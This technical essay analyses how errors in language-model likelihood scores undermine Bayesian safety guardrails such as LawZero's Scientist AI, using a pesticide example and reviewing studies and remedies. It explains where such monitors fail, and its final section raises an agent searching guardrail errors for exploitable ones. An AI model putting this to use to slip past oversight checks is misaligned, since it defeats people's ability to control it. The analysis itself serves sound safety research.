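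Statisticians already use neural networks to estimate likelihoods that have no usable formula, for models that are easy to simulate. *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (Frazier, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) analyses how much simulated training data this takes. More real observations make the ideal posterior narrower, so the same error in the learned likelihood matters more. The number of simulations must therefore grow faster than the number of observations. For a model with five parameters and ten summary statistics, under one assumption about smoothness, 1,000 observations require about 178,000 simulations.

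They tested a closely related method, in which the network estimates the posterior directly, on a model of tiny particles that weaken steel. With 1,000 observations and 1,000 simulations, ranges meant to contain the true rate of particles 80% of the time did so 97% of the time, so they were much too wide. With a million simulations, the ranges contained the true rate 80% of the time, as intended.

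The bound of exp(2nε) leads to a similar conclusion. To guarantee that errors shift the log-odds by no more than one nat, every log score must be accurate to within 1 ÷ (2n) nats, which is 0.001 for 500 observations and 0.00001 for 50,000. A fixed language model cannot keep meeting this requirement as the data accumulate, because its accuracy does not improve.

More training also fails if the real data look unlike anything in the simulations. Frazier and colleagues show this with the direct method on a time-series model in which the variance of a long series cannot be much below one. When the observed variance was 0.99, more simulations brought the network's answer closer to the exact posterior, but when it was 0.01, more simulations did not help. These networks also have an easier task than Scientist AI would, because they learn from a simulator that represents each theory exactly, and no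 such simulator exists for a theory stated only in words.

### Scores that define no single posterior

The model that assigns 72% instead of 60% is wrong but coherent, meaning its scores obey the rules of probability and define one posterior. A language model's scores can also contradict each other.

When two pesticide tests are done on separate cultures, their order carries no information. If one is positive and the other negative, the exact score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under the true theory and 0.25 under the rival, in either order. But a language model that sees the tests one after the other might score them differently depending on the order. Under the true theory, it might give the first test a 60% chance of being positive, then give the second a 75% chance if the first was positive and a 50% chance if it was negative.

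| Order of the results | Score under the true theory | Posterior of the true theory | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, then negative | 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 37.5% | 11.9% |
| Negative, then positive | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| Exact scores, either order | 0.24 | 49.0% | 15.2% |

A guardrail with a limit of 13% would allow the release or block it depending on which result somebody typed in first.

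Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain the problem in terms of exchangeability. Probabilities are exchangeable if reordering the observations leaves their joint probability unchanged, and a Bayesian's must be exchangeable when order carries no information. Conversely, by de Finetti's theorem, exchangeable predictions always correspond, under mild conditions, to Bayesian updating from some prior over some set of theories. Predictions that depend on the order do not correspond to any such updating with independent observations.

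They also derive a weaker condition, the martingale property. Given the same data, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one. The scorer in the table violates this condition. Before either result is known, it gives the first test a 60% chance of being positive and the second a 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50% = 65% chance. Averaging over the possible first results changes the forecast, although no new data has arrived. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination", and they found violations in several language models.

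Developers could score each test in a separate prompt and multiply the scores, so that order has no effect. This is correct only if the tests are independent under the theory. For a theory in which cells become more sensitive with every dose, the prompt for each test has to include the earlier tests.

Training on order-dependent scores produces a compromise between them. The rule for generative flow networks described earlier reduces the squared gap between the log of the network's output and the log of the score. If training shows the two orders equally often, the best the network can do is match the average log score, which gives the true theory a posterior of 40.9%. If 90% of the training examples put the positive result first, the posterior is 38.2%, so the answer depends partly on how the developers shuffled the data. The contradiction between the orders is detectable because it keeps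 the training loss above zero, whereas the coherent misreading of 60% as 72% produces no such sign.

The model's scores for a test's possible results can also fail to add up to one. Suppose that, in separate prompts, the model gives a positive test a probability of 0.72 under the true theory and a negative test 0.40, for a total of 1.12. After one positive and one negative test, the raw scores give the true theory a posterior of 53.5%. If developers first divide both scores by 1.12, the posterior is 47.9%, so the favoured theory changes even though the data are the same.

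If the probabilities a model gives to the possible results under a theory add up to more than one, that theory gains a steady bonus over many observations. When they add up to one, misreading a rival can slow an exactly scored true theory but cannot make the rival win, because D is never negative. Without that constraint, the rival can win. For example, if the model gave both possible results a probability of 0.56 under the rival, the rival would gain an extra 0.113 nats per test, more than five times the true theory's advantage of 0.0201. After 500 tests, the exactly scored true theory would be about 47 nats behind.

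## How large and how systematic the measured errors are

The errors in the pesticide example were invented. Researchers have measured real ones, but mostly in a different task. In a typical experiment, a language model sees some data and forecasts the next observation, which requires it to carry out all of Bayes' rule. A model that supplies a learned likelihood does only part of this, estimating how probable the data would be if a given theory were true. The forecasting results are therefore indirect evidence about errors in learned likelihoods.

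### Whether the probabilities fit together

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for incoherent forecasts. They gave each model a series of observations whose order carried no information, then had it generate more. Under the martingale property, the model's forecasts should stay the same on average as it generates these observations. The researchers counted a violation when their test statistics fell outside the range expected from a Bayesian forecaster.

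In the first experiment, the models saw 50 flips of a biased coin. Most models, with GPT-4 the main exception, passed when they generated 25 more flips, but violations became more frequent when they generated 100. Another experiment used 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, and every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. The last experiment described 80 invented patients in words. Of the patients with a certain symptom, 70% had a disease, compared with 30% of those without it. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed this experiment.

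These tests show that the forecasts drift, but they do not measure the drift in nats per observation. The long runs are also a harsh test, because a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. A scorer does not need to generate long sequences, so the failures on short runs are more worrying.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested a more ordinary use, in which Llama 3.1 8B answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. The drift mostly disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers the model had given independently, and fine-tuning also reduced it. These results are encouraging, but a scorer would normally give only the first answer, where the drift is largest. The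 experiment also tests only whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, so the probability they settle on could still be wrong.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion than Falck's group. All the models they tested began with a bias towards heads but updated in a broadly Bayesian way as they saw more flips. The researchers attribute most of the remaining error to the starting bias, but the models also gave old flips too little weight. The best-fitting rule multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a fixed factor at each new flip, and this factor ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across models.

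Even with a discount of 0.91, a record of any length counts for no more than about 11 flips. With the same discount, the true pesticide theory's average lead over its rival could not exceed about 0.22 nats, however many tests the laboratory ran. The coin's bias did change halfway through this experiment, so some forgetting was useful.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) provides the most direct check on likelihoods by comparing two ratios from the same model. In one example, the first ratio is how many times more probable the model finds a stated taste for "social observers" if the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. The second is the factor by which the model's odds of Austen over Shakespeare change after it reads about that taste. By Bayes' rule, the logarithms of the two ratios must be equal.

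Over 6,460 such comparisons, the odds moved only 30% to 48% as far as the likelihoods implied, depending on the model. They moved in the right direction 64% to 76% of the time. If the likelihoods favoured Austen by 3 nats, even the best model's odds would typically move only about 1.4 nats. The test cannot show whether the likelihoods or the odds are wrong. But a developer who computed a posterior from the model's likelihoods would get a different answer from one who asked the model for it directly. Training for consistency might remove the disagreement without making either correct.

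### What the errors amount to in nats

One of Gupta's experiments comes close to a scorer's actual task. The researchers told the models how often a coin lands on heads and then asked for the probability of heads. Models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) gave roughly 70% regardless of the stated frequency. For a coin that lands on heads 20% of the time, this error lowers the correct theory's log-likelihood by an average of 0.53 nats per flip.

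In this case, the error is also nearly the same for every theory, but it is still harmful. If all statements about the coin lead to the same 70%, they all get the same likelihood, and no amount of data can distinguish them. The 20% theory should gain 0.19 nats per flip over the theory that the coin is fair, but it gains nothing. Instruction-tuned models did better, especially when the stated probability was 0% or 100%, but were still biased towards heads.

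Other studies report errors as differences between probabilities, which Pinsker's inequality converts into a minimum loss in nats. If a model's probability for a yes-or-no outcome is off by e, the theory that implies the correct probability loses at least 2e² nats per observation on average. An error of 10 percentage points therefore means a loss of at least 0.02 nats per observation, which is about the true pesticide theory's whole advantage over its rival.

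Three studies from 2026 allow a conversion:

- Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed models 100 coin flips and compared their forecasts with the Bayesian ones.
- Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked for probabilities based on tables of past cases or on clinical notes, with known correct answers.
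- Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, had models choose among three flights for a simulated traveller whose earlier choices they had seen.

| Task | Model | Typical error | Cost in nats per observation or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin described as 20% heads | Several small models without instruction tuning (Gupta and colleagues) | About 50 points | 0.53 |
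| Coin flips, one per message | Qwen 2.5 3B (Samanta and colleagues) | 26 points | At least 0.14 |
| Coin flips, ten per message | Qwen 2.5 3B (Samanta and colleagues) | 15 points | At least 0.05 |
| Clinical notes | Qwen3-8B (Sun and colleagues) | At least 30 points | At least 0.18 |
| Table with three features | GPT-5.5 with reasoning (Sun and colleagues) | At least 8 points | At least 0.01 |
| Table with five features | GPT-5.5 with reasoning (Sun and colleagues) | At least 13 points | At least 0.03 |
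| Flight choice | Gemma 2 9B trained on true answers (Tsvilodub and colleagues) | | About 0.46 |
| Flight choice | Gemma 2 9B trained on Bayesian answers (Tsvilodub and colleagues) | | About 0.15 |

The figures from Sun's group are minimums because they come from reported reductions in squared error, and the original error must have been at least as large as the reduction. The flight figures are averages of the reported divergences over right and wrong choices, after the researchers adjusted the Bayesian forecaster to be about as decisive as the models.

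Nearly all of these errors exceed 0.02 nats. A scorer whose errors were this large and always favoured the same rival could easily reverse the verdict on the pesticide. But the table gives total error, and only the part that consistently favours one theory accumulates in proportion to the amount of data. Most of the tasks also involve no theory stated in words. The experiments therefore show that the errors are large enough to matter, but not how much of the error is systematic.

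The error also depends on how the data is presented. In the two rows for Qwen 2.5 3B, the model saw the same kind of data, but putting ten flips in each message instead of one cut its error by more than 40%.

### Errors that lean one way

Bias between kinds of theory is harder to measure, because researchers have to know which theories a model assigns probability to. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) uses a game in which the player sees a few numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and judges which others belong with them. The theories are either rules, such as "even numbers", or intervals, such as "20 to 30". Bazigaran and Sohn fitted a Bayesian model to the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of numbers. The best fit gave all the prior probability to rules, compared with 90% for people.

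A version of the model that uses only the theory with the highest likelihood, without a prior or any averaging, fitted o1-mini's answers even better. This may be the more worrying result for a guardrail, because a Bayesian forecast gets much of its caution from averaging over theories. When o1-mini was shown a single number, it rarely generalised beyond it. Maximum likelihood would produce the same behaviour, since the narrowest theory always fits one example best. The experiment used one language model from 2024, and the other language models the researchers tried gave less systematic answers.

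A language model can also match words instead of weighing evidence. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) reports one record with two possible hidden states, A and B, in which the language model chose B almost exclusively, while an independent calculation gave most of the probability to A. Two of the five pieces of evidence literally described B, but the calculation combined all five with the prior. A correction fitted on other records restored much of the probability that the model had failed to give A. This single record shows that such errors happen, but it can't establish how common they are.

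Samanta and colleagues found biases closer to questions of harm, using 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Models gave a lower probability that the author was at fault when a simulated author told the story in conversation than when they read the same facts passively. The models also shifted responsibility to third parties in 14% to 19% of their replies. A scorer with this bias would favour theories that excuse the user, like the imagined scorer that rated a rare allergy as more likely than a clinic's mistake.

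The same study asked models to sort medical cases into four levels of urgency. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, models often rated "urgent" cases as emergencies. The larger models tended to downgrade cases that needed observation to "routine". The direction of the error depended on the case, so a check of average urgency could miss cases where a model understated the risk.

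Length is a further problem for likelihoods of text. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) estimates whether a claim is true by comparing its probability after a prompt that describes factual statements with its probability after one that describes false statements. Because the difference can grow with the length of the claim and depends on the wording of the prompt, the method divides it by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and averages over five pairs of prompts. Averaging is harmless, but dividing by length departs from Bayes' rule. If each token of a 200-token report favours a theory by 0.02 nats, the report should count for 4 nats. After the division it counts for 0.02, the same as a ten-token report with the same average per token.

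None of these studies measures differential error between theories that agree about ordinary data but disagree about harm, the error that matters most for the safety case. A simple experiment could use the two pesticide theories, which imply 60% and 50% positive tests. Researchers would ask a model to score the same test results under both theories, then swap which theory says the pesticide harms people and ask again. The exact likelihoods would not change, so any consistent change in the scores would be a bias for or against theories that predict harm.

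### Whether larger and newer models do better

On some measures, larger models make smaller errors. Imran and colleagues found that the agreement between a model's likelihoods and its updates rose steadily with size, although they tested only models of up to 14 billion parameters that had no training beyond text prediction. A 2023 study by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, even though GPT-4 did better on other consistency checks. Imran's group suspects that the 2023 study's measure penalised GPT-4 for being more confident. Gupta and colleagues found no benefit from size between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and the largest model was often the worst at learning from coin flips.

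*BayesBench* suggests one reason for the mixed results. In one task, a model had to work out which of four types a film viewer belonged to and then predict the viewer's rating of another film. Between the 3B and 70B versions of Llama, the distance from the Bayesian probabilities of the types fell from 61 to 45 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the distance for the predicted rating rose from 28 to 53. Some gap was unavoidable because the Bayesian calculation had more detailed information than the models. Still, a guardrail has to do both steps, weighing the theories and then working out how much harm they predict. In the coin task, small models often reacted too weakly to the flips, while larger ones often became too confident.

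Sun and colleagues tested the most recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and estimated the probability of an outcome for a new case. With reasoning on, these three models made no serious errors when cases had at most one feature. Errors appeared with three features and grew with five.

Much of this error seems to come from the theory the models assumed. The outcome depended only on how many features a case had, but the prompt did not say so. The models' answers were closer to the frequency among past cases with exactly the same features. With five features, 50 cases with the same number of features could be spread over ten combinations, leaving about five exact matches. Estimates from so few cases are noisy, but relying on them is defensible when the prompt doesn't explain how the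 data arise. A scorer would be given the theory, so this particular error may be weak evidence of how well it would do.

Training can also help. In the flight task, Gemma 2 9B matched the Bayesian recommendation about a third of the time before fine-tuning, which is chance level. It matched 69% of the time after training on the traveller's true choices, and 84% after training on a Bayesian assistant's recommendations. Neither trained version did significantly worse when Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the order of the evidence. But the second kind of training needs a Bayesian assistant that can calculate the right answer, and no such assistant exists for most theories stated in words.

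The size of the errors also depends on what the training rewards. When Sun and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B only for good decisions about patients, its decisions improved a great deal, but the losses due to wrong probabilities fell much less. Rewarding accurate probabilities reduced those losses more than twice as much. A system can therefore make better decisions without necessarily having learned to weigh evidence better.

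### Likelihoods from outside the model

Some recent systems do not use the model's own probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' method compares a theory's predictions with known labels, so it works even with models that expose only their text output. It also makes results more reliable. An earlier method that keeps only one theory had a squared error ranging from 1.08 to 48.30 across 15 runs on the same simple task. Keeping several theories and testing them against labels improved on a single run in all seven tasks.

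But the language model still has to apply each theory, and it may apply some better than others. Suppose it gets the right label 80% of the time with a complicated true rule and 85% of the time with a simple false one. If the method assumes a 5% error rate, the false rule gains an average of 0.15 nats per example over the true one. After 40 examples it is 5.9 nats ahead, a likelihood ratio of about 360. Estimating the error rate from the data, at about 17.5%, would reduce the gain to 0.08 nats per example and the ratio to about 22. The system would then be less overconfident, but it would still favor the false rule.

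The method has other drawbacks. It needs labels, and one version calls a language model three times for every theory at every step. That version also leaves the prior out of its rule for accepting a revised theory, because nobody can calculate how likely the language model was to write that theory. Zhang's group therefore describes its target as close to the posterior but not exactly it.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* turns theories into programs, so the system doesn't have to interpret a sentence each time it scores it. But a language model still writes the program, and if the program does not match the sentence, the score belongs to a different theory. The results can also depend on the order of the data, because the system considers only a limited number of theories at once. After seeing 30, 31 and 33, it tends to settle on numbers around 30,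 and later examples such as 24, 21 and 36 do not fully correct this. The researchers count this as a success because people do the same, but it would be a fault in a guardrail.

When a program cannot express the theory, the same system goes back to asking a language model for the likelihood. In a shopping task, for instance, the language model judges how well a customer's answer fits a particular shampoo. Theories about new kinds of harm would often have the same problem, with no program to run and no past cases to supply the labels.

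## Whether conservative bounds survive a wrong likelihood

After 500 pesticide tests, the true theory, whose likelihood is misestimated, has a posterior of only 0.14%, and a guardrail that averages over theories allows the release. A guardrail that uses the highest chance of harm given by any theory in the cautious set might still block it, depending on the set's cut-off. At 0.1%, the set includes the true theory, so the guardrail uses that theory's 30% chance of harm. If the cut-off is 1%, only the rival theory remains and the guardrail allows the release. The 2024 harm bound shows how low the cut-off must be when the likelihoods are exact, but learned likelihoods require a lower one.

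### The bound with an allowance for error

Bengio and colleagues (2024) leave open how to correct for errors in a learned estimator. The extension below is a new, unpublished derivation from their proof.

It makes two assumptions. First, at every step, the learned probability of the actual observation under the true theory is at least exp(−ε) times the exact probability (at most ε nats too low). Second, for each theory, the learned probabilities of all possible next observations add up to no more than one.

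As before, the proof follows the inverse posterior of the true theory. When an observation z arrives,

new inverse = old inverse × (average learned probability of z over all theories) ÷ (learned probability of z under the true theory)

In the expected new inverse, the actual chance of z no longer cancels the divisor exactly, and the chance divided by the divisor can be as large as exp(ε). The average learned probabilities still sum to at most one, so the expected inverse grows by a factor of at most exp(ε) per step.

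Dividing the inverse by exp(εt) after t steps therefore gives a quantity that does not rise in expectation, and Ville's inequality applies to it. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) describes the inequality as a stronger form of Markov's, because it covers every step at once instead of a single moment. The result is:

With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory does not fall below δ × prior × exp(−εt) at any step t.

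Only underestimates for the true theory weaken this floor. Its rivals' scores can be arbitrarily wrong, as long as they add up to no more than one. If they can add up to 1.12, as in the earlier example of incoherent scores, the allowance needs another 0.113 nats per step.

### What the allowance costs

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%. With exact scores, the cut-off must be below 0.0005, however much data arrives. If ε is 0.01, the cut-off must be below about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ to last for 1,000 steps, and below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷ to last for 10,000.

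A falling cut-off lets false theories into the set and keeps them there, which can cause lasting false alarms. If the true theory is scored exactly, a false theory's score falls relative to the true theory's at a rate equal to its divergence from the truth. The cut-off falls by ε nats per step, so the false theory leaves the set only if its divergence is greater than ε. With an ε of 0.01 and a true rate of 50%, a false theory that implies any rate between about 43% and 57% stays in the set forever. If it predicts a disaster, the guardrail will always take that prediction into account.

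In the pesticide example, the language model gives a negative test a probability of 28% under the true theory instead of 40%, an error of 0.357 nats. The bound has to allow for this error on every test, including positive ones, whose probability the model overestimates. After 500 tests the allowance is 178 nats, and the floor is about 10⁻⁷⁹. With a fixed cut-off of 0.1%, the 95% guarantee expires after 9 tests, but at test 500 the true theory is still in the set, only 6.6 nats behind its rival. If 60% of tests continue to be positive, it drops out after about 525 tests.

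The same proof gives a tighter floor if the actual accumulated underestimate replaces εt. Overestimates on positive tests then offset underestimates on negative ones, leaving 16.6 nats after 500 tests instead of 178. But calculating this total requires the exact probabilities. Developers could estimate a typical total from theories they can run as programs, but they would have to assume the language model is equally accurate on other theories.

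The worst-case error is also hard to measure. Suppose developers check 1,000 randomly chosen scores and find none that is more than ε too low. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of all scores could still be too low by more than ε. At that rate, the next 1,000 observations would include about three such errors, and three errors of 4 nats each would exceed the entire 10-nat allowance in the example above. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists a closely related open problem: estimating how often a model's output has some property when the property is too rare for random sampling to detect.

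### Errors in the harm estimate

A guardrail can fail even with the true theory in the set if the language model misjudges how much harm that theory implies. Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider letting a language model specify which outcomes count as harmful, but note that it might be unreliable. If "the pesticide damages most cell cultures" implies a 30% chance of harm but the model estimates 3%, a guardrail with a 5% limit allows the release even when the cautious set contains the true theory.

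The bound therefore needs a second margin. If the harm estimate for the true theory is at most m percentage points too low, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest estimate in the cautious set + m

Unlike the allowance for likelihood errors, m does not grow with the number of observations, because the guardrail uses each theory's harm estimate only once. But m can easily be too large to be useful. With a limit of 5%, a margin of 5 percentage points would make the guardrail reject any action with an estimated risk above zero. A margin expressed as a ratio works better for small risks. If the estimate could be three times too low, the guardrail should lower its limit from 5% to 1.7%, which still allows an action with an estimated risk of 1%. Cell-culture tests cannot show how large either margin should be, however many are run, because they do not measure harm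 to people.

### Margins and abstention

LawZero's remedy is to add a safety margin and abstain where uncertainty is large. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that if the predictor is probably within a known distance of the ideal posterior, designers can lower the guardrail's limit by that distance. With a 5% limit and an error of up to 2 percentage points, the guardrail should block any action with an estimated risk above 3%.

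They expect more computation to reduce this distance. It does reduce approximation error, but even without that error, the learned-likelihood posterior is 29 points below the ideal one after 500 pesticide tests. A margin of 29 points would block every action, while a margin of 2 points only delays the mistake, and the guardrail first allows the release after about 200 tests instead of 140.

Abstention depends on the predictor detecting its own uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could also answer questions about the posterior, such as whether the posterior probability of harm is below 5%. The data and the prior determine the answer, so a predictor that assigns 60% probability to "yes" has not computed enough to be sure. But a predictor fully trained on the misread scores would not abstain, because the biased likelihood would make it confident in the wrong answer.

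Withholding an answer can also cause harm. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice, and they say that situations where it carries its own risks need a separate analysis. For example, blocking a new pesticide is not obviously safer if farmers would then keep using an older, more toxic one.

To choose an adequate margin, developers would have to know how far the predictor is from the ideal posterior on dangerous questions. The paper leaves to future work even the part of this distance from limited computation.

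### Giving the evidence less weight

Errors accumulate because Bayes' rule gives every observation full weight. Statisticians can slow the accumulation by raising the likelihood to a power between zero and one, which gives a "tempered" posterior. Lowering the power from one, which is ordinary Bayes, reduces the weight of the data until, at zero, the posterior equals the prior.

Grünwald and van Ommen call this power the learning rate, and their SafeBayes method chooses it from the data by checking how well different rates predict each observation from earlier ones. In one of their examples, about half of 100 data points lie exactly on the correct curve, and the rest scatter around it. Ordinary Bayes overfits, while SafeBayes chooses a learning rate of about 0.4 and predicts well. Across their experiments, SafeBayes did much better than ordinary Bayes when the models were wrong and hardly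 worse when they were right. Choosing the rate by Bayes' rule left it far too high.

SafeBayes needs no separate measurement of the scorer's errors and adds little unnecessary caution. However, it is designed to find the theory closest to the data as scored, which in the pesticide example is the rival. It also sets a low rate only when the ordinary posterior fails to settle on a few similar theories. Here the posterior settles firmly on the rival, so SafeBayes would probably leave the rate near one. With equal priors, no other rate above zero would correct the order either, because the theory with the higher scored likelihood stays ahead.

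Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, let the power shrink as data accumulate. They assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of data that a theory really does describe. So instead of asking how probable the exact data are, they ask how probable it is that the theory would produce data close to them. They measure closeness by relative entropy and treat the size of the corruption as unknown, with an average of 1/a nats. The answer is approximately an ordinary posterior with the likelihood raised to the power

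a ÷ (a + n)

where n is the number of observations. The data then never count for more than a observations. Miller and Dunson designed this for imperfect data, but a misread theory produces the same kind of gap between scores and observations.

Near 50%, an error of x in a probability corresponds to about 2x² nats. Setting a to 20 therefore allows errors of about 16 percentage points, roughly the size Samanta's group measured in Qwen 2.5 3B when each message contained ten coin flips. The misreading of 60% as 72% is within that range.

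When a is 20, the 500 pesticide tests count as about 19. The true theory is then only 0.25 nats behind, and its posterior is 44%. The estimated chance of harm is about 14%, so the guardrail blocks the release. More tests never bring the estimate below 13.6%.

The ranking is still wrong, though, and learning has almost stopped. Even with exact scores, the estimate could never rise above 18.4%, although the true risk is 30%. The result also depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 10% on the true theory instead of 50%, the estimate after 500 tests with misread scores would be 3.3%, and the guardrail would allow the release.

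Coarsening becomes more powerful in combination with the cautious set. Extending the proof above to coarsened posteriors gives a floor that stops falling:

With probability at least 1 − δ, the coarsened posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × prior × exp(−εa).

This follows because raising a set of numbers to a power below one and then averaging them gives at most the result of averaging them first and then raising the average to that power. Ville's inequality therefore still limits the rivals' combined lead, and the power reduces the total error allowance from εt to less than εa. With a prior of 1%, δ = 5%, ε = 0.01 and a = 20, a cut-off just below 0.0004 is enough for any amount of data. In the pesticide example, the floor is about 2 in 100,000 instead of 10⁻⁷⁹.

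False alarms are then harder to dismiss, because the evidence against them is also capped. In the example with a 1% prior, suppose a false alarm and the true theory start with the same prior, and the true theory now has nearly all of the posterior. The false alarm leaves the set only if it loses more than about 0.39 nats per observation. The two pesticide theories differ by only 0.02 nats per observation when read correctly.

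### Keeping several readings of a theory

Another approach is to accept that a sentence does not imply one exact likelihood. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a decision-maker who considers a set of likelihoods because poorly understood factors also affect the observations. A theory in this model combines a prior with a choice of likelihoods. The decision-maker discards any theory that explains the data too poorly compared with the best one.

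Suppose developers let "the pesticide damages most cell cultures" mean any rate of positive tests from 55% to 85%. After 300 positives in 500 tests, the best-fitting rate is 60%, which puts the theory about 10 nats ahead of its rival. A guardrail that uses the highest harm among the surviving theories then blocks the release.

The reading has to stay the same for all tests. In the survey's model, the likelihood can change from one observation to the next, so a theory could assign 85% to positive tests and 45% to negative ones, which adds up to 130%. The dangerous theory would then gain 0.21 nats per test on its rival even if the rival's 50% were exactly right, and no amount of testing would clear a low-risk pesticide.

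Developers can also treat each reading as a separate theory. With 31 readings, one for each whole percentage from 55% to 85%, each gets 1/31 of the original 50% prior, or 1.6%. One of the readings is exactly right, so the 2024 bound applies without an error allowance, and a cut-off of 0.08% is enough for a 95% guarantee. The loss from the misreading is now 3.4 nats once, instead of up to 0.357 nats per test.

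Using a range is the most attractive remedy when a theory leaves one number open, as it does here, because developers then only have to show that the range includes the right number. Asking several language models for a range may not be enough if they all misread the sentence in the same way. If the data are long reports instead of positive and negative tests, no short list of readings is sure to include the right one.

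A simpler alternative is to allow for error in the finished posterior. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014), by James Watson and Chris Holmes, considers every set of probabilities within a fixed radius of the posterior, measured by relative entropy, and uses the one with the highest expected loss. After 500 misread pesticide tests, a radius of 1 nat raises the estimated harm from 1.0% to 7.8%, so the guardrail blocks the release. After 2,000 tests, the same radius gives an estimate of only 2.3%, so the guardrail allows the release.

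*Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) warns of this problem. With a lot of data the posterior becomes concentrated, so a fixed radius permits little change to it and can give a false impression of robustness. The radius would have to grow from about 0.5 nats after 500 tests to 8.7 after 5,000 to keep the pesticide blocked. Choosing the right growth rate requires knowing how fast the likelihood errors accumulate.

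### Calibrating on past cases

Conformal calibration compares the system's final estimates with what happened in earlier cases, without using the theories. Suppose developers know the real chance of harm for 99 past pesticides. For each one, they subtract the guardrail's estimate from the real chance. They then sort the differences from smallest to largest and add the 95th to every new estimate. For a new pesticide from the same population, the corrected estimate has at most a 5% chance of being too low.

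This correction works whatever caused the errors, so it covers misread likelihoods, bad harm estimates and incomplete training together. It requires only that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, and it assumes less about the language model than any other remedy here.

The cases are hard to get. Developers usually know whether harm occurred but not how probable it was, and they have no past cases of a new kind of catastrophe. To reduce the failure rate from 5% to 0.1%, they would need at least 999 cases.

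The 5% is also an average over all pesticides, including those the guardrail blocks. If the guardrail releases one in ten, up to half of the released pesticides could be riskier than their corrected estimates. Similarly, a bound for the exploding slot machines held for most arms but often failed for the dangerous ones. Developers could calibrate separately on dangerous cases, but they would need enough of them and a way to recognise a dangerous case before applying the correction.

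The amount of unnecessary caution depends on the past errors. If the 95th difference is 6 points, a guardrail with a 5% limit has to block everything. If it is 1 point, the guardrail stays useful but would still release the misread pesticide.

### When the pesticide is safe enough

A guardrail that blocks everything would pass every check so far. To see whether this one is too cautious, suppose the rival theory is true, so the pesticide has a 1% chance of causing harm and half of the tests are positive. The language model still estimates that the dangerous theory implies 72% positive tests.

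The table gives the estimate that each guardrail compares with its 5% limit. The first two columns of figures are for the original pesticide, whose real risk is 30%. The range of readings is again 55% to 85%, and the guardrail discards a theory once its best reading is 1,000 times less likely than the best alternative.

| Guardrail | Dangerous pesticide, 500 tests | Dangerous pesticide, 5,000 tests | Low-risk pesticide, 500 tests |
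|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Posterior average plus 2 points | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Cautious set with the full error allowance | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Coarsened average, a = 20 | 13.7% | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| Worst case within 1 nat of the posterior | 7.8% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Range of readings | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Only the coarsened average leads to the right decision in all three columns. With it, the guardrail first allows the low-risk pesticide after about 115 tests, compared with about 17 for the ordinary average. But this result depends on the misreading, which makes the dangerous theory fit the low-risk pesticide's results especially badly. With exact scores, the coarsened estimate for the low-risk pesticide would never fall below 12.6%, and the guardrail would always block it, whereas with the ordinary average it would allow the pesticide after about 90 tests.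 Miller and Dunson acknowledge that the coarsened posterior can be more uncertain than it needs to be if the errors are smaller than expected.

An a between about 90 and 139 would eventually give the right decision for both pesticides, whether the scores were exact or misread. But finding that range requires knowing the real rates and risks, and a developer who correctly measured the misreading at 0.033 nats would choose an a of 30.

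The range of readings also allows the low-risk pesticide after about 1,375 tests. If the range started at 50% instead of 55%, it would never allow the pesticide, because the dangerous theory could then fit the data as well as the correct one. The cautious set with the full allowance never allows it either, because the set's cut-off falls by 0.357 nats per test while the dangerous theory loses only 0.108.

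Extreme caution can also remove the reason to run more tests. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) analyses a decision-maker who can pay for more observations and judges each option by its worst case, in which the observations are also less informative. Once the ambiguity is large enough relative to what is at stake, the best choice is to decide immediately. A laboratory that followed this rule might never run the tests that could clear a low-risk pesticide.

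## Whether errors stay uncoordinated when something searches over them

One wrong decision is enough to release the misread pesticide. LawZero's safety theorem instead covers harms that require many wrong decisions to fit together, and it limits the risk only if such patterns of error are rare among predictors. They probably are rare when each error arises separately, but errors can have a common cause, and an agent or a developer can search through scattered errors for the useful ones.

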